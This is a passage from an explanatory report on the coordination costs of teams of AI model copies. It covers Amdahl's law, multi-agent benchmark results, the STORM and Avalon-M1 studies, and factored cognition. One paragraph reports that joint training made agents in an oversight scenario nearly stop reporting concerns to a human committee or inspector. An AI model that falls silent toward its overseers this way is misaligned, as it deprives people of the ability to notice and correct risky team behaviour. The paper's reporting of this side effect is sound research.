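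Rossi and colleagues' own solution, CacheBack, sends only part of each cache. The receiver gives each sender its question, and the sender keeps the parts of its cache that receive the most attention from that question. With Qwen 3 8B, sending a quarter of the positions gave 55.3% correct answers, compared with 40.7% for written reports, and was 3.2 times faster. The senders also had the question when they wrote the reports. In a smaller test with 13 tasks, CacheBack kept 93% of the evidence needed for the answer after an eightfold reduction, while the best method that ignored the question kept 68%. At a 128-fold reduction, which is close to the ratio at the top of the reporting tree, CacheBack kept only 25%, and the other methods kept between 1% and 3%.

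## Which work cannot be split, however many copies there are?

Even if copies could tell each other everything instantly and for free, a project would still have a shortest possible duration. Suppose one copy could finish the project in one unit of time. Let p be the share of that time that goes to work the team can divide evenly, so that 1 − p goes to work only one copy can do at a time. With n copies, the divisible part takes p/n and the rest takes as long as before:

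time = (1 − p) + p/n.

The speedup is one divided by this time. When p = 0.9, ten copies finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, and 10,000 finish 9.99 times as fast. No team can finish more than ten times as fast, because the indivisible tenth of the work always takes a tenth of the original time.

This formula is known as Amdahl's law, although the paper behind it, Amdahl (1967), contains no equations. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions in typical jobs were for managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. He thought designers might halve that share but not reduce it by a factor of three, so parallel machines could be at most five to seven times as fast as a single processor. Speeding up the parallel part therefore achieves little unless the sequential part speeds up too. For a team of 100 copies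 with p = 0.9, a model that works twice as fast helps far more than another 900 copies.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people who get more processors usually take on a bigger problem. Three physics simulations at Sandia National Laboratories ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors than they would have on one, with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of only about 200 for a serial share of 0.4%. The simulations did better because they had been made larger to suit the machine, and their serial parts hadn't grown. If s is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, the speedup from n processors is n − (n − 1)s. For ten copies and s = 0.1, that is 9.1. A manager can use this formula to work out how much more a team can do by a deadline. Amdahl's law still applies when the goal is to finish a fixed project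 sooner, as Brooks's manager wanted.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies. Each team received twenty programming subtasks, assigned in advance. Of these, 18, ten or four were independent, depending on the version. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from five copies to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times, respectively. The measured speedups came in the same order, and teams gained almost no speed in the version with four independent subtasks.

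Speedups in the most divisible version averaged about 2.2, significantly below the law's limits, which range from 1.8 for two copies to 3.6 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash caused most of the shortfall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wasn't significantly below the limit. Some shortfall is unavoidable with five copies because they can't split 18 equal subtasks evenly. At least one copy has to do four, which lowers the limit from 3.6 to 3.3.

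### Steps that need earlier results

Debugging was Brooks's example of work where each step depends on the one before. Many copies can sometimes shorten such a sequence by trying several possibilities at once. Suppose one of 1,000 successive changes broke a program, and testing a version takes an hour. One copy can halve the range with each test and find the bad change in ten hours. Nine copies testing evenly spaced versions can cut the range to a tenth each hour and find it in three. With 999 copies the search takes one hour, which is only ten times as fast as with one copy. Searching this way also requires knowing every possible next step in advance, which a team rarely does for a series of design decisions.

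*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* shows what can happen when a team splits up sequential work anyway. The latest version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, one of five architectures (a single agent or one of four kinds of team) and one of six benchmarks. The nine models include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table compares single agents with teams in which an orchestrator directs three other agents.

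| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with orchestrator | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
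| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

All four kinds of team gained at least 57% on financial analysis and lost at least 39% on PlanCraft. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. In financial analysis, agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations separately before the orchestrator combined their findings.

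Amdahl's law doesn't explain why a team would do worse than one agent, since it only limits the gain. According to Google's summary of the study, communication left too little of a fixed budget for the task. But the study describes that budget inconsistently. It reports matching the maximum number of iterations in one passage and total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, in another. The listed settings allow a single agent 10 iterations, while the three agents under an orchestrator get up to 45 between them. The study's figures for successes per thousand tokens also imply that these teams used about three times as many tokens as a single agent.

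*PACE* classes the budgets as only approximately matched. Under its rule for comparing unequal budgets, a team's loss to a single agent that used no more resources shows that coordination didn't help. A team's win shows a benefit from coordination only if the single agent's budget was at least as large. The PlanCraft losses therefore still count against coordination, but extra computation may account for part of the 80.8% gain. The unequal budgets also weaken Google's explanation of the losses, because the teams apparently had more tokens than the single agent. Splitting a short chain of actions among different agents seems a likelier cause.

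The study also proposes that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. PlanCraft is above that threshold and financial analysis is below it, so the two explanations are hard to separate. However, single agents did even better on WorkBench, and teams with an orchestrator did almost as well there as single agents. The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than the study suggests. When the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks, the term for diminishing returns is no longer significant (p = 0.105). The term that remains significant shows only that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents.

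Tran and Kiela (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave single agents and teams equal numbers of thinking tokens on questions that take several linked steps to answer. Across three model families, single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela's argument depends on the single agent using its context well, so a chain of reasoning over a very long text could still be worth dividing.

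### Waiting for people and experiments

Some steps require waiting for something no copy can do, such as running a clinical trial or giving legal approval. If this waiting takes up 5% of a project's original duration and no other work can happen in the meantime, adding copies can make the project at most 20 times faster.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats human judgment as the serial part of AI-assisted work. Suppose a task contains E decisions, and a person must specify the fraction ν that the model can't infer. Total human effort is then

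H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E,

where the other three terms are the average effort per decision for checking the work, correcting it and dividing the task. A project twice as large therefore needs twice the human effort, however many copies work on it. Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the formula isn't evidence that human effort must grow this way.

The effort per decision can still fall a great deal. In another part of the model, a person reviews the work often enough to keep the chance of no errors between reviews at 80% or more. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, this takes a review every 22 steps, or about 227 reviews in a 5,000-step project. At 99.9%, it takes a review every 223 steps, or about 22 in total. Several people can also review different parts at once. Human decisions must be made one after another only where one depends on another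 or where a single person has to make them all.

Waits for physical processes are harder to shorten. In Liang's example, an AI could design a drug in seconds, but the drug would still need years of clinical trials. Copies can use the time to prepare for each possible result. Two possible results require two plans, but a series of ten yes-or-no experiments has 1,024 possible outcomes. Preparing for all of them would save planning time between experiments but would not shorten the experiments.

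### Parts that are hard to separate

Other work has no fixed order and no outside wait, but its parts affect one another so much that dividing them creates more work than it saves. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, give a rule for deciding when to split a group of tasks:

sum of all tasks > longest task + re-exploration + alignment.

Re-exploration is workers' effort to rediscover what the orchestrator already knows, and alignment is the effort to make their results consistent. Four tasks of 10,000, 8,000, 6,000 and 4,000 tokens take 28,000 tokens in sequence. In parallel, they take as long as the longest task, 10,000 tokens, so splitting them saves time only if re-exploration and alignment together add less than 18,000. This extra work often comes from dependencies missing from the plan, such as naming conventions or a shared design decision.

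SquidAgent forks every worker from the orchestrator, and its scheduler then assigns no overhead to re-exploration. The orchestrator also writes down shared conventions before parallel work begins. Across nine tasks, SquidAgent was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code. Shared weights make forking possible, which reduces the overhead of dividing the work, but they don't make the parts of a task more independent.

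To see how interfaces can outgrow the work, suppose a program of N tokens is cut into k equal parts, and a copy needs i tokens of description for each other part that its own depends on. If every part depends on every other, each copy has to hold

N/k + (k − 1)i tokens.

If five copies split the 3.3-million-token repository and i = 1,000, each would hold 664,000 tokens, only 4,000 of which describe other parts. With 58 copies, the team would read more interface text than code. If each part depended on only four others, it would take more than 800 parts for that to happen. This is a large part of the argument for Parnas's narrow interfaces between modules.

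The context window also limits the size of program that can be split among copies, because each copy must fit its part and the interfaces that part needs into one window. Cutting the program into more parts makes each part smaller but adds interfaces. If every part depends on every other, a program of N tokens with interfaces of i tokens each takes up the least space per copy, roughly 2√(Ni) tokens, when it is split into about k = √(N/i) parts. A million-token window can therefore handle a program of at most about 250 million tokens when i = 1,000, or 25 million when i = 10,000. The practical limit is lower because each copy also needs room to work.

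### Any copy can take any part

Differences in skill can limit how a human team splits its work, but copies of one model avoid this limit because they all have the same skills. Suppose a project needs 60 days of database work, 20 days of interface design and 20 days of testing. Three human specialists who can't do each other's jobs need 60 days, and the designer and tester are each idle for 40 of them. Three copies that can do all three jobs at the same speed as the specialists need just over 33 days if the work divides evenly.

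Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that when tasks are assigned in advance, one slow agent can delay the whole team. They add that agents that choose tasks as they go can work around a slow one, though this leads to more conflicts and messages.

### Eight engineers in one codebase

When any copy can edit any file, two copies may each change code that the other depends on. Developers often give each agent its own workspace and merge the results at the end, but by then the agents may have built on incompatible decisions. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces STORM, a system that keeps all agents in one workspace and checks for conflicts at every edit.

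STORM numbers the versions of each file and records which versions each agent has read. It accepts an agent's edit only if none of those files has changed since the agent read them. For example, if one agent reads a file of helper functions and writes code in another file that uses them, but a second agent changes the helpers in the meantime, STORM rejects the first agent's edit. It reports what is out of date so that the agent can try again, then briefly reserves the file it is editing, which prevents two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's work. Agents also write a one-line comment above each block of code to explain its purpose.

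Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python libraries with most of their code removed. A manager divided the missing code among "engineers", all running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Maximum engineers | Average number used | Share of all tests passed | Average pass rate per library | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.0 | 38% | 71% | $199 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 46% | 83% | $292 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 70% | 87% | $429 |

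The larger teams got more done in the same total time, about 13 hours, which is the kind of gain Gustafson described. Each engineer could take up to 80 steps per task, so larger teams also had more computation available. Going from two to eight engineers cost about $7.30 for each additional percentage point of tests passed, compared with an average of $5.20 per point for the team of two.

Dividing the work became harder as the team grew. With four engineers, 22% of first-round tasks overlapped with another engineer's files, and with eight, 35% did. The share of reviewed edits that passed fell from 81% to 67%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the division of tasks limits further growth more than STORM does. Files that many agents need also become bottlenecks, because STORM rejects an edit if another agent has changed the same file, even in an unrelated function.

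STORM doesn't consistently beat a single agent. With four engineers, it raised Sonnet's average pass rate per library from 66.4% to 82.5%, but lowered Qwen 3.6 Plus's from 75.3% to 70.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 65.2% to 63.2%. It did raise all three models' pass rates when tests from all libraries were pooled, which gives large libraries more weight. On chardet, a library that detects text encodings, a single agent passed 99.7% of tests with every model, while the STORM teams passed 22.1%, 38.8% and 1.3%. Other results look much less stable. On Jinja2, STORM raised Sonnet's pass rate from 0% to 47.1% but lowered Qwen's from 98.8% to 0%.

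Without the comments, Sonnet passed only 26.6% of all tests instead of 46.2%, barely more than the 24.6% it passed with separate workspaces. An agent can learn from the version check that a file has changed, but it also needs to know what the other agent was trying to do.

### Sixteen copies and one bug

A job can be easy to divide at one stage and nearly impossible to divide at the next, as happened when copies of Claude wrote a C compiler in an Anthropic project. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The result could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three types of processor.

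The agents had no orchestrator and no way to send messages. Each worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a task through the shared text files, and merged its changes into the common version when it finished. A fresh session then started with an empty context and picked another task. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress notes so that each new session could work out the state of the project. He also kept test output short so that it wouldn't fill their context windows.

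At first there were hundreds of separate failing tests, and each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel, which was one huge task, so claiming tasks no longer helped. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini made the work divisible again by using GCC, an established compiler that already handled the kernel correctly. His test software compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files weren't the problem. If it failed, the software could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow down the cause. This let agents fix different bugs in different files.

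A made-up example shows why this worked. Suppose Claude's compiler mishandles 60 of 3,000 files. Compiling the whole kernel always fails, but a random selection of 60 files contains only 1.2 bad ones on average. If a selection contains exactly one bad file, repeatedly halving the selection finds that file in about six more builds. Another agent's selection has only a 2% chance of including the same file, so the agents rarely duplicate each other's work. The selections differ because of the test software's random numbers, not because of the model.

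The method didn't remove every dependency. Some pairs of files failed together although each worked without the other, and finding them required another search. With 3,000 files, there are about 4.5 million possible pairs. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests for every change. The random selections worked only because GCC could correctly compile the rest of the kernel, but a team building something new usually has no finished version to fill in for the missing parts.

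## How much coordination cost do real teams of copies pay?

A working team incurs every kind of coordination cost at once. The most detailed measurements of the total probably come from Avalon-M1, the organisation of copies with a chief executive and up to eight specialists.

The chief executive reads the task, plans the team and writes a role description for each specialist. The agents then share a folder of files, an archive for longer documents and a message board with channels. Each agent chooses whether to receive a channel's posts in full, as snippets or not at all. It can also read any teammate's entire context word for word, which human colleagues can't do with each other. Messages reach an agent only between its turns, so they never interrupt it.

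Zarov and colleagues trained the model to work this way through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns rewards more likely. Each team received a single reward, and training credited every agent equally for it, including any that contributed nothing. Each attempt also had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. The limit favoured working in parallel, because a team that got more done before time ran out earned more.

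### One formula for all the costs

Zarov and colleagues describe a team's speed with an extended version of Amdahl's law. If one agent needs one unit of time for a project, n agents need

time = (1 − p) + p/(nφρ) + d.

| Term | Meaning | Costs it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − p | Share of the work that only one agent can do at a time | Partitioning limit |
| φ | Share of the agents' time that goes to the task itself | Communication, and any reading-in that takes working time |
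| ρ | Share of the divided work that turns out to be useful | Differing mental models, duplicated work, a poor division of tasks |
| d | Delay from coordination during which no work gets done | Planning, hiring, waiting for answers |

The terms match the four costs only loosely. Onboarding, for instance, has no term of its own. It lowers φ if an agent reads notes while the others work, and adds to d if everyone has to wait for the newcomer.

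Suppose nine agents work on a project that is 90% divisible. They spend 70% of their time on the task (φ = 0.7), 80% of what they produce is useful, and coordination adds a delay equal to 5% of the time a single agent would need for the project. The nine are worth 9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.04 fully effective agents, and the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/5.04 + 0.05 = 0.33 of the single agent's time. The speedup is about 3, compared with 5 for the same team without any losses. Removing only one loss doesn't help very much. The speedup rises to 3.6 with no time spent on communication, 3.4 with no wasted work, and 3.6 with no delay. The value of φ is close to what Zarov and colleagues measured in their largest teams, but the other inputs are invented.

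A team beats a single agent only if nφρ is greater than p/(p − d), which is 1.06 in this example. Two agents with the same losses would be worth 1.12 effective agents and would finish only 5% sooner than one. If d is as large as p, no team of any size is faster. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions where a trial takes less than three minutes, an Avalon-M1 team took three times as long as one agent because planning and hiring took up so much of the time.

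Communication lowers φ, but it can raise ρ by preventing duplicated work and catching errors, so minimizing communication does not minimize coordination cost. In training, teams that hardly coordinated scored below average, and so did teams that spent more than 40% of their time coordinating. Teams allowed two to four specialists did best when they spent 5% to 15% of their time coordinating, and teams allowed five to eight did best at 15% to 20%.

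### Time spent on teammates

Zarov and colleagues measured how much working time agents spent on coordination in 12,852 training runs on long tasks, most of them software projects and the rest betting simulations. They counted time spent on actions directed at other agents or at the organisation, such as posting, reading channels, reporting and hiring. These actions took up 12.0% of working time in teams allowed one specialist, 26.7% in teams allowed four and 30.4% in teams allowed eight.

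They compared this growth with two simple models, which both assume that each line of communication takes a fraction c of the time of both agents on it. In the all-pairs model, every agent talks to every other agent and spends c(n − 1) of its time on communication. In the tree model, agents communicate only along the n − 1 lines of a reporting tree, so the average share is 2c(n − 1)/n, which stays below 2c. The tree model fits well with c = 0.162. It predicts 28.3% for a team of eight agents, and the measured share was 30.3%. The all-pairs model fits worse than a horizontal line.

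If the tree model held for larger teams, the coordination share would level off at about 32%, and even a thousand agents would spend two thirds of their time on the task. Under the all-pairs model with its best value, c = 0.048, total time on the task would peak at about 11 agents. Nobody has checked either prediction, because Zarov and colleagues' largest team had nine agents.

The teams didn't operate as reporting trees, because specialists spent more time on one another than on the chief executive. They spent at most about 3% of their time on the chief executive at any team size, and up to 12% on one another in the larger teams late in training. The number of pairs who exchanged private messages grew in proportion to the number of specialists, N. The number of times agents opened a teammate's context grew as N^1.87, which is close to quadratic and nearly as fast as the number of possible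 pairs.

The coordination share mostly leaves out this reading, because it counts the tokens agents write and the time their tools take, but not the time agents need to process what they read. Omitting that time is reasonable, because a copy reads about 300 times as fast as it writes. But everything an agent reads also takes up space in its context window, which holds only about 131,000 tokens in this system, and the share doesn't count that space at all.

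Zarov and colleagues list other weaknesses. They excluded time spent waiting for messages, and they counted all use of the shared archive as coordination. Excluding archive use lowers the average coordination share per agent from 21.3% to 12.5% and shrinks the tree model's advantage. The AI model also chose how many specialists to hire, so hard tasks may have led to both larger teams and more discussion.

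### What the extra specialists produced

Lines of code grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. Doubling the number of specialists therefore raised output by a third, and eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. Part of this apparently severe loss comes from how Zarov and colleagues counted, because N leaves out the chief executive, who can also write code. Going from one specialist to eight means going from two agents to nine, so even a team with no losses would write only 4.5 times as much, giving an exponent of about 0.73.

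Counting the chief executive, a team 4.5 times as large wrote 2.3 times as much. Output therefore grew roughly as team size to the power of 0.57, which means output per agent drops by about a quarter each time the team doubles. Gote and colleagues found a drop of 22% to 30% among open-source developers. The two studies measured different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that copies lose much less output per member than people do.

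The job also limits how much code there is to write. Many of the tasks were to write a new version of an existing program to a fixed specification. The exponent was 0.31 on such tasks and 0.66 on open-ended ones. Training also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so some specialists may have had little to do.

### What changes when copies train together

Early in training, 71% of the teams' opening plans for building a program from scratch assigned each component to a different agent. By the end of training, 36% did. The share of plans in which one agent owned the code while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%, and lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of hires. A lead did twice as much production work as another specialist and used 6.5% of its actions for coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists. They opened the lead's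 context 15 times as often as a peer's.

This is roughly Brooks's surgical team. The reward depended on how well the team did the task, not on how it was organized, so dividing the code among several owners apparently hurt these teams' performance even though their members shared weights. However, the model had learned from human writing about management, and its harness (the software that runs the agents) imposed a chief executive from the start. Zarov and colleagues don't know how much the new structure itself contributed to better scores.

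The trained model scored higher on 12 of 16 benchmarks when it worked as a team of up to nine instead of alone, with an average gain of 3.6 percentage points over all 16. The same harness lowered the average scores of models without this training. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA developed from the same base model, did worse as a team on 12 of the 16 and fell by 2.7 points on average. A larger model, Inkling Small, also did worse on 12 and fell by 5.2 points. Much of the coordination cost in untrained teams therefore probably comes from a lack of practice, though Zarov and colleagues caution that the two models may have struggled with the harness's tools rather than with cooperation. Training can reduce the loss in either case.

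The comparison may still favor the trained team, because about 90% of the training tokens came from teams. Zarov and colleagues lacked the resources to train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. Such an agent might have done better alone than their model did.

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would train models to coordinate instead of writing elaborate instructions for them. At the time, Anthropic's research tool still relied on prompts that fixed the helpers' roles and told the lead agent how many to start. OpenAI has since moved toward training. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, said the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for exchanging messages. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason without other agents. Messages from other agents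 disrupted their reasoning, and they seemed inclined to work alone. Brown called cooperation very difficult to train.

Joint training doesn't improve every kind of cooperation. Zarov and colleagues had eight copies play a stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses between a small guaranteed payoff and a larger one they get only if at least six players choose it. Early in training 98% of choices were for the larger payoff, but by the end only 56% were. The copies explained that they couldn't be sure what the others would do, so sharing weights evidently didn't give them much confidence in predicting one another.

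Training also had a side effect on human oversight. In one scenario, eight agents could take control away from a human committee. None did, but the share of runs in which an agent raised a concern with the inspector or the committee fell from 100% early in training to at most 7%. Reports also nearly disappeared in a scenario about a cyberattack, while in a third scenario they declined and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect the cause is that training never rewarded agents for reporting concerns to anyone outside the team, but they didn't test that explanation.

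### One agent with the same number of tokens

On most benchmarks, a team with up to eight specialists wrote four to eight times as many tokens as one agent. Because any system might do better with that much extra computation, Zarov and colleagues added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to write as many tokens as the team before submitting its answer. In the other, eight agents attempted the task separately, and another copy chose the best answer.

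| Benchmark | One agent | Team, up to eight specialists | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight separate attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-Proof Bench) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
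| Software changes (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

Where the team beat one agent, the extra tokens alone recovered about four fifths of the gain. The eight separate attempts scored within a point of the team on average, but they did much worse on JobBench and much better on BrowseComp. Finding an obscure fact takes only one correct attempt out of eight, if the selector recognises it, but someone has to combine the parts of a professional report.

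So a team that spends about 30% of its time on coordination gets roughly the same score per token as an agent that spends none. The benefits of dividing and reviewing the work appear to have offset the time spent on coordination, at least outside programming. But the single agent may be a weak baseline. Whenever it tried to submit early, the software prompted it to keep working, and on four of the 14 benchmarks it scored lower with this rule than without it.

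The team's clear advantage is speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent with equal tokens (48 minutes instead of 132 on an olympiad problem, for example) and a little over half as long as the separate attempts. These times are calculated from the longest chain of dependent steps, assuming fixed reading and writing speeds, so they exclude delays from busy servers.

### Do more copies give better results, or only faster ones?

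Anthropic has measured the same trade-off on larger models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a team of five copies found 85.4% of the facts in BrowseComp, and a single copy found 84.3%. The team took a fifth of the time, but this does not show that it had no coordination cost. The shorter time partly reflects a lower token limit, since each team member had to stop at one million tokens while the single copy could use up to 10 million in a row. When measured problem by problem, the team was no faster on the easiest questions and typically about three times as fast on the hard ones.

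An orchestrator that waited for all its helpers before continuing scored 88.5%, the best in the comparison, so teams can also find more. On ProgramBench, where agents have to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, three copies reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as one. By the end of the run, the team and the single copy had nearly the same score.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) extends the comparison to 100 copies working for up to 24 hours. According to Understanding AI, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Zarov and colleagues also report that the 100 agents organised themselves differently depending on the task. When they formalised mathematics for a proof checker, about a dozen became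 intermediate leads, but on a task about a knowledge base they stayed a flat group.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building software, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. A customer who isn't in a hurry could let one agent think longer instead of paying for a team.

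The largest known team produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Its roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which is about 100 years of work for one copy. Brown said he had no evidence that the problem needed that many agents. He thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried because such runs are so expensive. He gave most of the credit to the underlying model and said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent".

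The agents didn't coordinate entirely by themselves either. According to Zarov and colleagues, they could message each other only within their own group. OpenAI's researchers decided which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups. Meanwhile, two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had used the same broad approach with a language model to solve three related, somewhat simpler problems. Buckmaster called it a month's work, according to Understanding AI. Their result supports Brown's view that the model mattered more than the size of the team, although a small group may not have been able to solve the full problem on that schedule.

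A September paper from researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley is the best evidence that teams can do more than save time. Understanding AI reports that teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team reached the end. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

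Context windows could explain such a result. A single agent on a very long task has to compact its history repeatedly, while a team keeps more of the details spread over several windows. If so, the advantage should shrink as single agents get better at managing long histories. Several fresh starts may also make the whole effort less likely to get stuck on one mistake. The paper covers too few cases to show how common this kind of gain is.

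### How fast do the returns diminish?

Economists summarise the losses from parallel work in a single number, λ. A team of n workers makes progress n^λ times as fast as one worker, so λ = 1 means that working in parallel causes no loss. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that λ is 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI quotes him as saying this is "very much in line with estimates from economists" for human teams.

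At these values, ten agents work 3.2 to 5 times as fast as one. A hundred work 10 to 25 times as fast, so they use 4 to 10 times as many agent-hours on the same job. If Ord's range applied to the Navier–Stokes run, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of the 88 hours that 10,000 took, and one agent would have needed one to six years. These figures only illustrate the formula, since Ord's estimate is for a different model and nobody knows whether one value of λ holds from one agent to 10,000.

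The team formula gives a reason to doubt that it does. Under a power law, adding agents always makes the team faster, but under the team formula a team can never finish in less time than (1 − p) + d. In the earlier example, with nine agents, 1% more agents makes the team about 0.54% faster, which happens to fall within Ord's range. With ninety agents and the same values of p, φ, ρ and d, 1% more agents makes it only 0.11% faster. An exponent measured on small teams can therefore be much too high for large ones.

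Ramez Naam, a futurist, is more sceptical in an essay on the blog Noahpinion. He agrees that more agents solve many problems faster, but he thinks their ability to solve harder problems grows logarithmically at best, so each tenfold increase in agents would add the same number of points or fewer. He contrasts this with forecasts of rapid AI self-improvement. In one model, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In another, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software progress 2.6 times as fast, an exponent of about 1.4. Every measurement of teams of copies described so far is well below both assumptions.

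Ord's and Naam's readings conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns speed and the other concerns scores. Suppose one agent gains five points on a benchmark every time it gets ten times as long to work. With λ = 0.6, ten times as many agents do about four times as much effective work in the same period, which is worth three points. The team's score therefore rises logarithmically with the number of agents, even though its effective work follows Ord's power law exactly. The curve is flat mainly because the benchmark is hard, and it would also be flat for a single agent given more time. Coordination accounts only for the two-point difference between the team's gain and the single agent's.

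This weakens the case for blaming poor teamwork, but it doesn't remove Naam's objection to the forecasts. If research problems get harder in the same way, a million copies will contribute much less than their number suggests, whatever the reason. Naam wishes there were more data and expects to revise his view. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 contains some direct evidence about research. Anthropic can run as many copies as its computers allow, yet its internal measures don't show that AI has doubled the speed of development for a sustained period.

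### Why a total doesn't identify the cost

It's hard to tell from a speedup alone what limited it, as the ProgramBench result shows. Three copies were 1.8 times as fast as one. The formula gives that speedup if all the work was divisible and the agents lost 40% of their effort to communication and wasted work, but also if a third of the work was indivisible and they lost none. Better training or better messages could bring the speedup close to three in the first case but wouldn't help in the second.

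Testing teams of several sizes only partly separates the sources of loss. If the losses stay the same as the team grows, the formula becomes A + B/n, where A = 1 − p + d and B = p/(φρ). Measurements can then determine A and B, but not the four unknowns p, d, φ and ρ. A large A can come from indivisible work or from coordination delays. A large B can come from agents that talk too much, or from agents that talk too little and build things that don't fit together, and these two problems need opposite remedies. Ord's λ provides even less detail because it combines all these effects into one number.

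Zarov and colleagues go further by measuring φ directly, but their coordination share still mixes several costs. When a specialist opens the lead engineer's context, it may be learning about the project for the first time (onboarding), correcting a wrong idea of the design (differing mental models) or checking whether a file is ready (communication). All three appear in the record as the same action.

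Telling these causes apart takes an experiment that changes only one thing. Liu and colleagues did this when they tested STORM without explanatory comments, keeping the weights, the tasks and the checks for conflicting edits the same. The agents passed fewer tests. Because nothing else changed, the drop must come from what they no longer knew about one another's work, and not from the partitioning limit or a lack of skill.

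## Can copies that see only small pieces solve a large problem?

Even without the comments, STORM's engineers could open one another's files. Some AI safety researchers have proposed teams in which each member would receive one small question, answer it without seeing the rest of the project, and pass the answer back.

*Factored Cognition*, from the non-profit research organisation Ought, uses that term for solving difficult problems by combining small, mostly independent contributions from agents who don't know the big picture. In its thought experiment, you have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Together you do about 25 hours of thinking. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the total passes 2,500 hours, although nobody has thought for more than 15 minutes. The factored cognition hypothesis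 is that such a team can solve hard problems in general.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an unlimited version of this idea in 2016. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgment precisely. Developers could approximate it by training a model to imitate Hugh and letting copies of the model consult one another. Christiano didn't know whether the result would be as capable as the underlying model allowed.

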